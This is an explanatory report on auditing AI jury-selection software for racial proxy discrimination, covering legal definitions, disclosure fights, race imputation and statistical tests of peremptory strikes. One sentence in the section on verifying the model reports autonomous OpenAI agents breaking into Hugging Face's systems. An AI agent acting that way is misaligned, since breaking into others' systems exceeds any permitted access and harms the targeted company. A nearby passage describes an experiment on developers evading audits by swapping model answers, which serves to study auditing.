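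Researchers disagree about both capacity and use. For capacity, some accept any statistical association between P and S, while others require S to be among the causes of P. For use, some measure the effect of changing P while holding every other input fixed, while others also count the effects of that change on other inputs. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives almost no weight to an applicant's degree subject and a lot to years of programming experience. Studying software engineering leads to more programming, so the degree subject matters a great deal under the broader approach. Similarly, a juror model might give no weight to postcode and a large weight to distrust of the police. If living in a heavily policed area causes distrust, the broader approach would count the postcode as well.

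A feature's capacity to reveal a protected trait may not be the reason a model uses it. Suppose education widens people's vocabulary and also weakens their religious belief. A hiring model that rewards a wide vocabulary will then tend to mark down religious applicants. Vocabulary has some capacity to reveal religion, and the model uses vocabulary. Yet Prince and Schwarcz would not call this proxy discrimination, because vocabulary predicts good work through education and would still do so if religion were unrelated to both vocabulary and good work. Tschantz calls the narrower kind of proxy discrimination they have in mind "capacity-induced", meaning that the model relies on the feature because of its capacity to reveal the protected trait.

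### Why discrimination is wrong

Hellman thinks that refining the definitions won't show which one is correct, because people use "proxy" in all these ways. She focuses on the practical question of when the law should treat P as if it were S, and so demand the same strong justification for using it. Her answer depends on two further disputes.

One question is what it means to treat someone worse "because of" race. Hellman describes Jack, who consciously rejects race as a consideration but unconsciously rates a Black candidate below a white one. Jack has discriminated by race if "because of" refers to whatever caused his decision, but not if it refers to the reasons he acted on. Only intentional definitions of a proxy can be right on the reasons view, while all three families of definitions remain possible on the causes view.

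The other dispute is about why the law protects some attributes. Hellman thinks treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them. Combined with the causes view, this makes P a proxy for S when S is causally connected to P and using P would send much the same message as using S. A hiring model that marks down graduates of Wellesley College, well known as a women's college, uses a proxy for sex. A university preference for students whose parents did not attend college is not a proxy for race, even if the university adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students. Hellman considers Unintentional Redlining a closer case and leans towards calling postcode a proxy there, because people associate refusing loans by postcode with its racial history.

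Johnson would dispute the claim that nobody can choose among the descriptive definitions. Hellman replies that Johnson reaches her own definition by looking for cases that feel "morally dubious", which reintroduces the moral question. But Johnson could treat moral unease as fallible evidence that a feature is a proxy without making it part of the definition.

A more practical objection is that two auditors with identical data could disagree about what a strike expresses. One might see striking jurors with convicted relatives as a routine precaution, while the other might see it as an insult that draws on a stereotype about Black families. Hellman does not defend her two answers in the paper, but offers them to illustrate how such answers would settle cases.

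### Can a technical rule settle the matter?

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, takes the sceptical case further. It opens with Bhagat Singh Thind, an Indian immigrant who applied for citizenship when federal law restricted it to white people and people of African descent. A federal appeals court asked the Supreme Court whether a "high-caste Hindu" born in Punjab was white, which meant inferring Thind's race from his caste, ancestry, religion and birthplace. The justices held that he was not white. The article argues that if officials have always assigned race by such features, nobody can cleanly separate race from its proxies.

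The article also finds that modern courts have been inconsistent, calling geographic location and ancestry proxies for race but declining to do so for pending criminal charges and some hairstyles closely associated with Black people. Programmers now make similar choices by intuition, with little legal supervision. Removing the effect of race from every input doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes that race can be separated from those inputs. Nor does limiting unequal outputs, because someone must decide how much racial difference is acceptable.

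Against the claim that some proxies are really part of race, Hellman argues that the distinction makes no practical difference if the law should treat a normative proxy exactly as it treats the protected attribute. An employer who refuses to hire wheelchair users discriminates by disability whether wheelchair use is a proxy for disability or an aspect of it. The broader point that choosing a definition is a political act seems right, but once a court has chosen a rule, an auditor can still measure whether the facts meet it.

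Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, defines a feature's "proxy power" as a combination of its correlation with the protected attribute and its contribution to the prediction. When two models predict equally well, Fagan would require the one with less total proxy power. For models too close to separate, he suggests that lawmakers develop a cap as they gain experience. He illustrates the cap with R-squared, the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. An analyst adds race to a finished model and measures how much R-squared rises. Under a cap of 5 percentage points, a model would fail if R-squared rose by 6.

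Measuring proxy power by how much R-squared rises when race is added to a model gives stronger proxies lower scores. R-squared rises only by what race explains beyond the other features, and a perfect proxy already explains everything race could. If neighbourhood A were entirely Black and neighbourhood B entirely white, adding race to a model that used postcodes would not change R-squared at all, and the model would pass any cap on the increase.

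Measuring proxy power by the rise in R-squared can miss a complete proxy, as Fagan's example of a bank shows. The bank predicts defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts, which together explain 100% of the variation. When the analyst adds marital status, both features lose all their predictive power, so they are complete proxies for it. But R-squared stays at 100%, so this measure puts their proxy power at zero. Fagan also describes multiplying a feature's correlation by its importance, which avoids this error, though he warns that it can be inaccurate too.

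A cap on a better measure could still work in lending, where every bank wants repayment and can measure it. Fagan accepts that caps suit stable fields with explicit goals. Caps would work poorly in jury selection because each trial raises different issues and lawyers rarely write down what they are trying to maximise. Any cap would also involve the political choice that *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* describes, although people can contest a number that lawmakers set in public more easily than a programmer's intuition.

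### Which definitions fit an intent test

The intentional definition fits *Batson* directly, since both depend on why someone acted. Evidence of intent is mostly outside the model, in design documents, messages and notes about why somebody added a feature.

Definitions of a proxy that rely on historical discrimination fit badly with laws that require discriminatory intent. In *Feeney*, the Court upheld a veterans' preference despite the military's past limits on women. Showing that segregation explains why a postcode tracks race would not show why a prosecutor struck a juror. Fagan's caps also fit these laws badly, because he regards intent as irrelevant to them. A prosecutor who chose a feature in order to remove Black jurors would violate *Batson* even if the feature were a weak proxy for race.

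Capacity and use fit European Union law better, because direct discrimination there does not require intent. The EU's highest court has treated pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex, so refusing someone a job for being pregnant is sex discrimination whatever the employer's motive. Weerts and colleagues propose that a model discriminates directly when it contains a criterion linked in this way to a protected trait and applies it to someone's disadvantage. A postcode whose residents belong to several races would be a difficult case even under EU law.

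The strict, "only" form of the statistical definition can help a *Batson* challenger show intent. A prosecutor who does not know that the postcode works through race does not act because of race when he follows the model. But if an auditor shows him that the postcode predicts nothing among jurors of the same race, and he keeps following the model, it is hard to say that he acts merely "in spite of" the racial effect, because the postcode is useful to him only as a sign of race. He is less like someone who knows that a useful feature happens to burden one group than like the employer in *Hazen Paper* who supposes a correlation and acts on it.

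Fagan similarly argues that knowingly using a near-perfect substitute for race that adds nothing else amounts to discrimination. He cites the Supreme Court's remark in *Bray v. Alexandria Women's Health Clinic* (1993) that "A tax on wearing yarmulkes is a tax on Jews." Neither *Bray* nor *Hazen Paper* involved a statistical model, so a judge would have to extend them to cover one. Prince and Schwarcz would go further, allowing a finding of intent against anyone who keeps using an AI system they know is discriminating. *Feeney* rules out their proposal if it treats mere knowledge of unequal results as intent.

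The argument weakens quickly once the feature has any predictive value apart from race. If the postcode still has 10 of its 26 points among jurors of the same race, the prosecutor can say he wanted those 10 points, and the judge must decide whether to believe him.

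## Getting access to the model and to data on race

When the defence objects in the running example, it knows which eight jurors the prosecutor struck and little else. The prosecutor has the model's scores, the vendor has the model, and the court may have a record of each juror's race. What an audit can prove depends on how much of this the defence can obtain.

### What each level of access allows

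An auditor may get anything from a printout of the model's recommendations to the vendor's internal emails.

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can do with it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A log of the model's inputs and recommendations for the panel | Compare recommendations by race, and look for similar jurors whom the model ranked differently | Why the model ranked them as it did |
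| The right to query the model | Change a juror's address and see whether the score moves, or score thousands of invented jurors | Which of the model's internal calculations track race |
| The weights, meaning the numbers the model learned in training | Search those calculations for any that track race and affect the score | Whether a feature predicts votes only through race |
| The training data, with past jurors' race and votes | Check whether a postcode predicts anything among jurors of the same race | Why someone included the postcode |
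| Design documents and messages | Read why the vendor added or kept a feature | Why the lawyer followed the model |

Under a law that requires intent, internal documents can matter more than the model's weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside assessment of leading AI companies, lists approval emails, request tickets and decision logs among the records auditors may need. The training data may be less useful than they seem, because a vendor that deleted race from them may no longer know which past jurors were Black.

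Access to a model's internal layers adds little for some audit questions. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small models with differing gaps between two groups' average outputs, then trained a separate network to estimate each model's gap. Raising the number of queries from 4 towards 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1, provided the estimating network was reasonably large. Access to the models' internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is calculated from outputs alone, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

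Seeing scores as well as yes-or-no recommendations helps. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), raw scores cut the number of queries to about a third on one dataset, where the models' true gaps were close to the limit being tested. A defence lawyer who can get only one thing from a vendor might therefore ask for an account that returns a score for any invented juror.

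### Obstacles during a trial

Jury selection moves too quickly for a full audit. Lawyers usually receive the list of jurors only on the day of trial, according to a practitioner in ABA Journal's *AI tools can help litigators pick jurors*. The judge rules on a *Batson* objection while the panel waits. A full audit has to come later, and it depends on what people saved.

Vendors treat their models and training data as trade secrets. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviews 15 American enforcement actions over algorithms and finds that companies often gave investigators incomplete or inconsistent information, sometimes because their records were poor and sometimes as a strategy. Investigators may then have to rebuild an old version of a model from fragments of code and deployment logs.

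One response is to request less than the whole model. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) consider job applicants who must prove that an employer could have used a less discriminatory model. With test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of training data, an applicant can train as few as seven small models and estimate how fair a large one could be. This estimate addresses a disparate impact question and would not prove purpose under *Batson*, but a judge may be more willing to grant a narrow request like this than a demand for full access.

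The other main obstacle is the work-product doctrine, which protects material that lawyers prepare for litigation and gives the strongest protection to their opinions and impressions. The commentary *Hobson's Choice?* (Presnell on Privileges, 2022) accepts that the doctrine covers a prosecutor's notes on jurors.

### The secret rating system in *Jones*

No court appears to have ruled on whether a party must disclose its jury-selection software. The closest decision concerns a rating system that prosecutors ran by hand. At Bryan Jones's murder trial in San Diego in 1994, members of the prosecution team read the jurors' questionnaires and gave each juror a number. When the defence objected to strikes against Black jurors, the prosecutor cited the scores, saying that one woman had rated "13th lowest of the whole group". The judge accepted his explanations without seeing the system.

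Twenty years later Jones asked for the notes. Justice Kruger (2021) wrote for the California Supreme Court in *People v. Superior Court (Jones)* that the prosecutor had given up any work-product protection over them by relying on an undisclosed rating system to explain his strikes. A lawyer who only glances at notes to recall a juror's answer does not give up protection. If notes also reveal trial strategy, the prosecution can ask the judge to read them in private and redact those parts.

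The reasoning in *Jones* applies well to software. A prosecutor who says that the program ranked a juror near the bottom is relying on a system that neither the judge nor the defence can examine. But if the prosecutor follows the program and says only that the juror seemed hostile to the police, the ranking is not at issue. *Jones* therefore gives lawyers a reason not to mention their software, so the defence has reason to ask, on the record, whether the prosecutor used any.

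The California Court of Appeal went further in *Box v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2022). It held that once a defendant has made a prima facie case, the work-product doctrine does not give jury-selection notes blanket protection, even if the prosecutor never relied on them. The prosecution must identify the passages that reveal its strategy and ask for redactions. The trial judge had read 34 pages of notes in private and refused to release them, and the appeal court told him to reconsider. Courts outside California need not follow either decision.

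Judges disagree about whether the work-product doctrine protects what people type into AI systems. Bradley Heppner, a fraud defendant, used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on his possible defence. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) let prosecutors read the reports because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared nor requested them. Wilson Elser's *Divergent two federal courts chart seemingly opposite paths on work product protection* describes *Warner v. Gilbarco*, decided the same month, in which a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected the ChatGPT prompts and outputs of a woman representing herself. According to Proskauer's *Michigan federal court protects AI assisted litigation work product*, the judge reasoned that such programs are "tools, not persons", so using one does not hand the material to an adversary.

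A prosecutor who personally queries juror software has a stronger claim to work-product protection than Heppner had, because the doctrine exists to protect lawyers' thinking. The claim is weaker for the vendor's model, because the vendor built it before the case and sells it to other customers. A challenger can expect a work-product objection to a request for the prompts and scores, and a trade-secret objection to a request for the model.

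### What a judge can order

Besides private inspection and redaction, a judge can order broad disclosure after a conviction. The North Carolina Superior Court's *Order Granting Statewide Discovery* (2021) required the state to give a defendant materials from across North Carolina for his claims under the Racial Justice Act, a state law that allowed death-row prisoners to challenge their sentences as racially biased. The judge relied on the court's inherent authority to compel disclosure of facts relevant to a post-trial motion.

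Such requests can fail if they look speculative. Baker McKenzie's *United States early court approval for AI document review* (2026) describes a case in which LinkedIn had used AI to sort documents for production to the other side. The court refused to order more disclosure about the tool's performance, because judges rarely examine a party's review process without evidence of a specific deficiency. A *Batson* challenger would do better to start from an anomaly, such as the prosecutor keeping a white juror who gave the same answers as a Black juror he struck.

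Judges can also set rules before jury selection starts. Chief Judge Saylor's *Order on Use of Juror Information* barred both sides in a lawsuit against Google from using potential jurors' private information during voir dire. Judge Orrick, another federal judge, has a standing order on research into prospective jurors and sanctioned GoPro's lawyers over their conduct in 2025, according to Mondaq's *When jury duty means surrendering your digital life*. Judges who can restrict juror research could also require each side to disclose its ranking software and save the results.

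### What a lawyer should keep

A lawyer who uses ranking software should save the model's name and version, any prompts, and everything the model received about each juror, including copies of social media posts, which the juror may later delete. The lawyer should also save the scores of all 40 panel members, because a comparison requires scores for the jurors who stayed as well as those who left.

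Recommendations that the lawyer did not follow are just as important. Suppose the model had recommended striking four Black and eight white jurors, and the prosecutor used his eight strikes on all four of the Black jurors and four of the white ones. The result would match the running example, but the prosecutor himself would have chosen to spare half of the white jurors on the list and none of the Black ones.

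Good records can also clear a lawyer. Kruger cites a case in which a prosecutor's detailed notes on individual jurors helped defeat a defendant's claim that the prosecutor had struck Jewish jurors. ABA Journal's *ABA ethics opinion addresses jury selection discrimination from consultants and AI technology* reports that, under the American Bar Association's ethics opinion on jury selection, lawyers should use "due diligence" to gain a general understanding of a ranking program's method. A lawyer could satisfy that duty without keeping any records for an auditor to examine later.

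### Showing that it is the same model

An audit is evidence about the strikes only if it tests the version of the model used in choosing them. Vendors retrain and update their products, and a vendor under suspicion has a motive to fix its model before anyone tests it. Momus, for instance, has changed its account of whether it uses race, so testing its current product could not show what a customer used in 2020.

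Access to the model's answers alone does not solve this problem. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer that cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. They chose the most similar input they could that reversed the model's decision. When the auditor saw only yes-or-no decisions, it detected the swap no better than chance, however many queries it made. Detection improved when it saw the model's raw score, and again when it saw the internal layers.

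Auditors may not get to test the right model, even after a serious incident. Goyal and colleagues report that when autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, three outside researchers investigated for six days but could not query the main model involved.

With a good log, an auditor can feed the saved inputs for all 40 jurors into the model that the vendor supplies and compare the new scores with the saved ones. Forty scores that match to several decimal places would be strong evidence that the model is the one used at trial. Matching recommendations would be much weaker evidence, because a vendor could remove a suspicious feature and still get the same eight names. A digital fingerprint of the model file, computed on the day of the trial, would be even stronger evidence than matching scores, but many vendors run their models on their own servers, so the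 lawyer never has the file. Comparing scores also works poorly for general-purpose chatbots, which may answer the same prompt differently each time.

### Where data on jurors' race comes from

An auditor also needs to know each juror's race, and jurors' own reports are usually the best source. *Automating Transparency Mechanisms in the Judicial System Using LLMs* (Shastri, Jain and colleagues, 2024) explains that some states require courts to collect demographic information from prospective jurors, but that it does not always reach the case file. In one federal civil case, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky sent out panel information that let the plaintiffs' lawyer tell that only one juror was Black.

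Elsewhere, the evidence is scattered. Mississippi prosecutors sometimes wrote "W" or "B" beside names on their strike sheets. The journalists who compiled the record of Curtis Flowers's prosecutor took scanners from courthouse to courthouse. Building the dataset took seven people almost a year. Shastri and colleagues explored whether language models could do part of that work.

If nobody recorded a person's race at the time, people may disagree about it later. The court in Box's case did not use questionnaires that asked for demographic information. When the prosecutor struck a prospective alternate juror, the defence lawyer believed that she was African American, the prosecutor did not, and the judge was unsure. For an intent test, the prosecutor's belief about a juror's race matters as well as the race the juror would have reported. A prosecutor who thought a juror was white did not strike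 her for being Black, although a model could still have given her a lower score because of a feature that correlates with race.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Auditors who have no record of a person's race use imputed race, an estimate from the person's name and address. They may be able to get the names and addresses from the court. In April 2026 a federal judge in New York agreed to release jurors' names, addresses and birth dates, under a protective order, to a defendant challenging the jury's composition, according to Mealey's *N.Y. Federal Judge Permits Juror PII Disclosure In Mass Shooting Trial* (2026).

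The standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. American regulators have used it in lending cases, because lenders generally may not record race outside mortgages. Its formula is:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ [the sum of P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) over every group r′]

Here r is a racial group, s is a surname and g is a place. P(r | s) is the share of people with the surname who belong to the group, usually taken from census tables. P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the place. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities for all groups add up to 100%.

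Suppose a county has 100,000 Black residents, 300,000 white residents and no others, and that 40% of the people with a certain surname are Black. Neighbourhood A has 9,000 Black and 1,000 white residents, which is 9% of the county's Black population and 0.33% of its white population. For a juror with this surname who lives in A, the Black term is 0.40 × 0.09 = 0.036 and the white term is 0.60 × 0.0033 = 0.002. The probability that the juror is Black is 0.036 ÷ (0.036 + 0.002), or 95%.

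Neighbourhood B has 1,000 Black and 9,000 white residents. For a juror with the same surname who lives there, the terms are 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.004 for Black and 0.60 × 0.03 = 0.018 for white, so the probability that the juror is Black falls to 18%. The method also assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives, which is false when relatives settle near each other.

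### How errors in imputed race distort a gap

Analysts often turn these probabilities into labels by assigning each person to the most likely group. Some labels will be wrong, and random errors shrink the measured gap between groups. Suppose a large set of strikes has the true rates from the running example, 40% for Black jurors and 13.3% for white jurors, and that 80% of the jurors labelled Black and 5% of those labelled white are actually Black.

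- Strike rate of jurors labelled Black: 0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × 13.3% = 34.7%
- Strike rate of jurors labelled white: 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 13.3% = 14.7%

The apparent gap is 20 points, while the true gap is 26.7. The apparent gap equals the true gap multiplied by 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, so an auditor who knew the error rates could divide by 0.75 to recover the true gap. This works only if the mislabelled jurors were struck at the same rate as others of their actual race.

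Real errors can be larger. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared imputed race with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters, using a version of the method that also draws on first names. The labels were right for 81% of voters, but the paper's counts imply that 32% of Black voters were labelled white. Of the voters labelled Black, 74% were Black, as were 11% of those labelled white. If everyone who is not Black were struck at the white rate, these error rates would make the 26.7-point gap look like about 17 points.

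Xin and colleagues then matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age group and gender in the same ZIP code. Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters' when the researchers used reported race. To isolate the effect of mislabelling, they replaced each premium with the average for the voter's reported race, then grouped voters by imputed race. The gap shrank to $1.71 because the group labelled Black now included many white voters. But when they compared the imputed groups using actual premiums, the gap was $3.42, larger than the gap by reported race. After they adjusted for age, gender and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still larger by imputed race ($2.27) than by reported race ($1.74).

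The gap grew because both the errors and the premiums followed the racial mix of each ZIP code. The same thing can happen with a juror model that relies on addresses. Suppose that equal numbers of jurors come from neighbourhoods A and B, and that a lawyer following the model strikes 40% of the jurors from A and 10% of those from B, whatever their race. The true strike rates are 37% for Black jurors and 13% for white jurors, a gap of 24 points. If the auditor labels jurors' race by neighbourhood alone, the apparent rates are 40% and 10%, and the gap grows to 30 points. The auditor has partly measured the model's use of addresses but reported the result as a difference by race.

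Imputed race is therefore most useful for studying many jury panels, where an auditor can check the labels against a sample of self-reports, and least useful for a single trial. If the auditor in the running example mislabels one of the four struck Black jurors as white, the strike rates become 3 in 9 and 5 in 31, and the gap drops from 26.7 percentage points to 17.2. A probability also cannot replace a juror's race in comparative juror analysis, which compares individual jurors.

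## Measuring whether the strikes fall unequally

Once the auditor has a record of each juror's race, the simplest measure is the strike rate for each race. In the running example, it is 40% for the 10 Black jurors and 13.3% for the 30 white ones, a ratio of three to one. But with only eight strikes, a lawyer who ignored race would sometimes produce the same split by chance.

### How often luck would do this

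*Statistical Testing of Peremptory Challenge Data for Possible Discrimination* (Gastwirth, 2016) recommends Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that a random draw from the panel would be at least as lopsided as the actual strikes. There are 76,904,685 ways to choose 8 people from 40, and C(10, k) × C(30, 8 − k) of them include exactly k Black jurors, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n.

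| Black jurors among the eight strikes | Number of choices | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 210 × 27,405 = 5,755,050 | 0.0748 |
| 5 | 252 × 4,060 = 1,023,120 | 0.0133 |
| 6 | 210 × 435 = 91,350 | 0.0012 |
| 7 | 120 × 30 = 3,600 | 0.00005 |
| 8 | 45 × 1 = 45 | less than 0.000001 |
| Four or more | 6,873,165 | 0.089 |

Luck would put four or more Black jurors among the eight in about 9% of such panels.

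Gastwirth explains that the test's formula holds for random strikes and also if the prosecutor ranked the panel and struck the eight people he least wanted, provided that the traits he disliked were equally common in both groups. The test therefore suits software that produces a ranked list. A tiny probability would mean that the ranking is related to race, whether through a proxy or through a trait that bears on the case.

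The 9% is not the probability that these strikes were due to luck, although judges have described such figures that way, because that probability also depends on how common biased lawyers are. A biased prosecutor whose odds of striking a Black juror are three times his odds of striking a white one would strike exactly four Black jurors on 30% of panels like this, compared with 7.5% for a neutral prosecutor. If one prosecutor in ten were biased in this way, the count would raise the probability that this one is biased from 10% to 31%. If half were, it would rise from 50% to 80%.

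Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. On this panel, a significant result requires at least five Black jurors among the eight strikes. The biased prosecutor would reach five only about 21% of the time, so the test would usually miss him. Gastwirth found the test about as weak for the panel in *Foster v. Chatman*, but the strikes there were so uneven that chance would match them only about once in 1,000 panels. For *Miller-El*, Gastwirth's figures imply about once in 150,000. Many disputes are closer to *Golphin v. Branker*, in which the prosecution struck 5 of 7 Black jurors and 13 of 31 others, a result that chance would match or exceed about one time in six. Because the test is so weak on small panels, a result that isn't significant is little evidence that a lawyer struck jurors fairly.

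A simple count of strikes against Black jurors is a poor measure of whether strikes fall unequally, because it ignores the makeup of the panel. Suppose a prosecutor uses five of six strikes on Black jurors. If 6 of the 30 people on the panel are Black, six random strikes would remove at least five Black jurors about once in 4,000 panels. If 20 of the 30 are Black, that would happen about one time in three.

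The auditor must also leave out anyone the lawyer never had a chance to strike. Will Craft (2019), a journalist at the American investigative news outlet APM Reports, found that Mississippi had made this mistake in a court brief. The state credited its prosecutor, Doug Evans, with accepting Black jurors who were too far down the list for him to reach. Suppose the lawyers in the running example had filled the jury after considering only 24 people, 5 Black and 19 white. The same eight strikes would then give strike rates of 80% and 21%, and the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least this large would fall from 9% to under 3%.

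### Replaying the model

An auditor with access to the model can run it on the records of fifty past panels, whereas nobody can make a prosecutor pick the same jury fifty times. Suppose each panel has 10 Black and 30 white jurors, the model recommends eight strikes on each, and 200 of the 400 strikes fall on Black jurors. A ranking unrelated to race would average two strikes on Black jurors per panel, or 100 in total.

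The standard deviation measures how far chance usually moves such a total from its expected value. For one panel, the variance is 8 × (10/40) × (30/40) × (32/39) = 1.23, where the last factor accounts for each strike shrinking the pool. Fifty panels have a variance of 61.5 and a standard deviation of 7.8, so an excess of 100 strikes is nearly 13 standard deviations. In the single trial, the excess of two strikes was only 1.8 standard deviations, below the two or three that statisticians usually regard as significant.

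The auditor should compare the number of strikes against Black jurors in each panel with the number expected if race made no difference, then add up the differences, as the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test does. Pooling all the jurors into one table can produce a racial gap that doesn't exist in any panel. Suppose a lawyer has 12 strikes in a capital trial with a panel of 30 Black and 10 white jurors, and 6 strikes in an ordinary trial with a panel of 20 Black and 40 white jurors. He strikes 30% of each group in the first trial and 10% of each in the second. The combined table shows him striking 22% of Black jurors and 14% of white jurors.

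In a very large replay, even trivial gaps become statistically significant. If a model struck one extra Black juror in every 20 panels, its total after 5,000 panels would be more than three standard deviations above the expected number. The auditor should report the size of the gap as well as its significance.

The 50-panel replay rules out luck as the source of the model's pattern and shows that the four strikes of Black jurors in the prosecutor's own trial were typical of the model's output. A neutral ranking would have recommended about two fewer on average, but the replay cannot identify which two jurors would have stayed. It also doesn't show why the model ranks Black jurors as it does, or that the prosecutor knew about the pattern.

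These measurements depend on replaying the model faithfully, with the version the prosecutor used, the same kinds of input, and panels from similar cases. In the test by Murthy and colleagues, which involved a dispute over a firing, the strongest predictors were opinions about diversity and hiring. Those opinions might matter much less in a burglary trial. The auditor also needs jurors' actual race, since errors in imputed race can shrink or inflate the measured gap.

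### Adjusting for other traits

A gap in strike rates can come from a lawful reason that applies to more Black jurors than white ones. Suppose, as before, that 40% of Black jurors and 20% of white jurors have a convicted relative. A lawyer strikes 50% of jurors who have one and 10% of those who don't, regardless of race. He therefore strikes 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26% of Black jurors and 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18% of white jurors. The raw gap is 8 percentage points, but there is no gap among jurors who gave the same answer about convicted relatives.

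Statisticians use the term "adjustment" for this comparison of like with like. *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions* (2026), a paper on police use of force, treats the two gaps as separate effects of race. One is the gap between people with the same non-racial profile, and the other is the gap between racial groups, each with its own mix of traits.

Adjusting for a trait misleads when the trait is itself a proxy for race. In the earlier example of two neighbourhoods, a lawyer who followed an address-based model struck 37% of Black jurors and 13% of white ones. Within each neighbourhood he struck both races at the same rate, so adjusting for neighbourhood removes the gap and hides the proxy the auditor was looking for.

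Many of the reasons that prosecutors give have this problem. According to DeSoto County News' *Investigation*, Mississippi Today reviewed more than 50 appeals and found prosecutors citing education, job history, experiences with the police and relatives in prison. Adjusting for all of these will produce a smaller gap than adjusting for none. Neither choice is a technical error, but only the first tests whether the stated reasons could account for the strikes.

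Experts in North Carolina disagreed over whether to adjust for jurors' reservations about the death penalty. O'Brien and Grosso (2023), in *Report on North Carolina Jury Selection Study*, examined strikes in 176 capital proceedings. The state's expert, Fan Li, re-analysed the data and estimated that prosecutors were 1.45 times as likely to strike Black jurors as others. Mitra and Roy (2023), two other biostatisticians, put the ratio in *Expert Report* at 1.58 after adjusting for 28 factors, including those reservations, and at 1.75 when they left the reservations out. They argued that Black Americans' doubts about the death penalty reflect a history of discrimination, so the trait is not race-neutral.

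That argument applies the historical definition of a proxy to a regression. The lower figure is more relevant to a *Batson* claim, because a prosecutor may strike someone for doubting the death penalty if that is his actual reason. A substantial gap remains with either figure, so the choice matters little here.

Adjusting for jurors' answers can also make a lawyer look fairer than he was, because his questions affect those answers. *It's Still about Race* (DeCamp and DeCamp, 2020) points out that prosecutors may question Black jurors harder to find a reason to object to them. A juror who faces 29 questions is more likely to give an awkward answer than one who faces a single question.

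### The Mississippi evidence

Some of the fullest data on strikes come from the Mississippi district where Evans prosecuted Curtis Flowers six times. Reporters found 418 trials from 1992 to 2017 and established jurors' race in 225 of them (Craft, 2018, *Mississippi D.A. Doug Evans has long history of striking Black people*). Evans's office used 71% of its 1,275 strikes on Black jurors, which cut the Black share of the pool from 35% to 21%. Defence lawyers then used 91% of their strikes on white jurors, and the final juries were 32% Black, so the disparity in strikes was almost undetectable from the final juries alone.

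For 89 of the trials, the reporters also had full transcripts of the questioning. They coded jurors' answers into more than 60 variables and used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a strike. The odds of being struck were about six and a half times as high for a Black juror as for a white juror who had answered the same way.

Odds compare the people struck with the people kept, and an odds ratio exaggerates the ratio of strike rates when strikes are common. In the running example, the prosecutor's odds of striking are 4 to 6 for Black jurors and 4 to 26 for white jurors, a ratio of 4.3, while the ratio of strike rates is 3. An odds ratio of six and a half therefore does not mean that prosecutors were six and a half times as likely to strike Black jurors as white jurors.

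DeCamp and DeCamp used 42 variables to estimate how likely each juror in the same 89 trials was to be Black, then paired Black and white jurors whose estimates differed by less than one percentage point. In the 618 pairs, prosecutors struck 46.0% of the Black jurors and 10.2% of the white ones. Before matching, the rates were 51.5% and 10.6%, so differences in recorded traits explained little of the gap.

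The reporters' model had a weakness because they chose its variables by discarding insignificant ones step by step. *Detecting Racial Bias in Jury Selection* (Dunn and Zhuo, 2021) instead searched for the best set of variables of each size, and race was among the most important at every size. Without race, the model was worse at telling struck jurors from the rest. Its score fell from 0.815 to 0.672, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The recorded answers were therefore poor substitutes for race in predicting these prosecutors' strikes.

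The most detailed analysis is by a team at Carnegie Mellon University. Guo, Kennedy and Ben-Michael (2025), in *Nonparametric Assessment of Racial Disparities in Prosecutorial Peremptory Strikes*, studied 741 Black and 1,541 white jurors whom the state could have struck. They adjusted for 120 covariates, including jurors' answers, the judge, the county, the prosecutor and the type of crime. They estimated the gap as the average, over all jurors, of:

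[m₁ + A × (Y − m₁) ÷ p] − [m₀ + (1 − A) × (Y − m₀) ÷ (1 − p)]

Here Y is 1 if the state struck the juror and 0 if not, and A is 1 if the juror is Black and 0 if white. One model predicts m₁ and m₀, the chances of a strike for a Black juror and a white juror with the same traits. Another predicts p, the chance that a juror with those traits is Black. The terms containing Y correct the first model's errors, with the most weight on jurors whose race is unusual for their traits. Statisticians call the method doubly robust because the estimate is sound if either model is right.

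The adjusted gap was 37 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 31 to 42, and the odds of a strike were nearly seven times as high for Black jurors as for white jurors. The team has presented these results in slides and a short article, and Guo wrote in March 2026 that the full paper would appear soon.

| Analysis of the 89 trials | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Craft | Logistic regression on answers and trial details | Odds about 6.5 times as high for Black jurors |
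| DeCamp and DeCamp | 618 matched pairs, 42 variables | Strike rates of 46.0% and 10.2% |
| Dunn and Zhuo | Best set of variables, and a decision tree | Score falls from 0.815 to 0.672 without race |
| Guo and colleagues | Doubly robust estimate, 120 covariates | Gap of 37 points, odds 6.9 times as high |

These four analyses use the same records, so their agreement shows that the gap does not depend on the method, but not that other offices behave the same way. The North Carolina figures do show a gap in the same direction.

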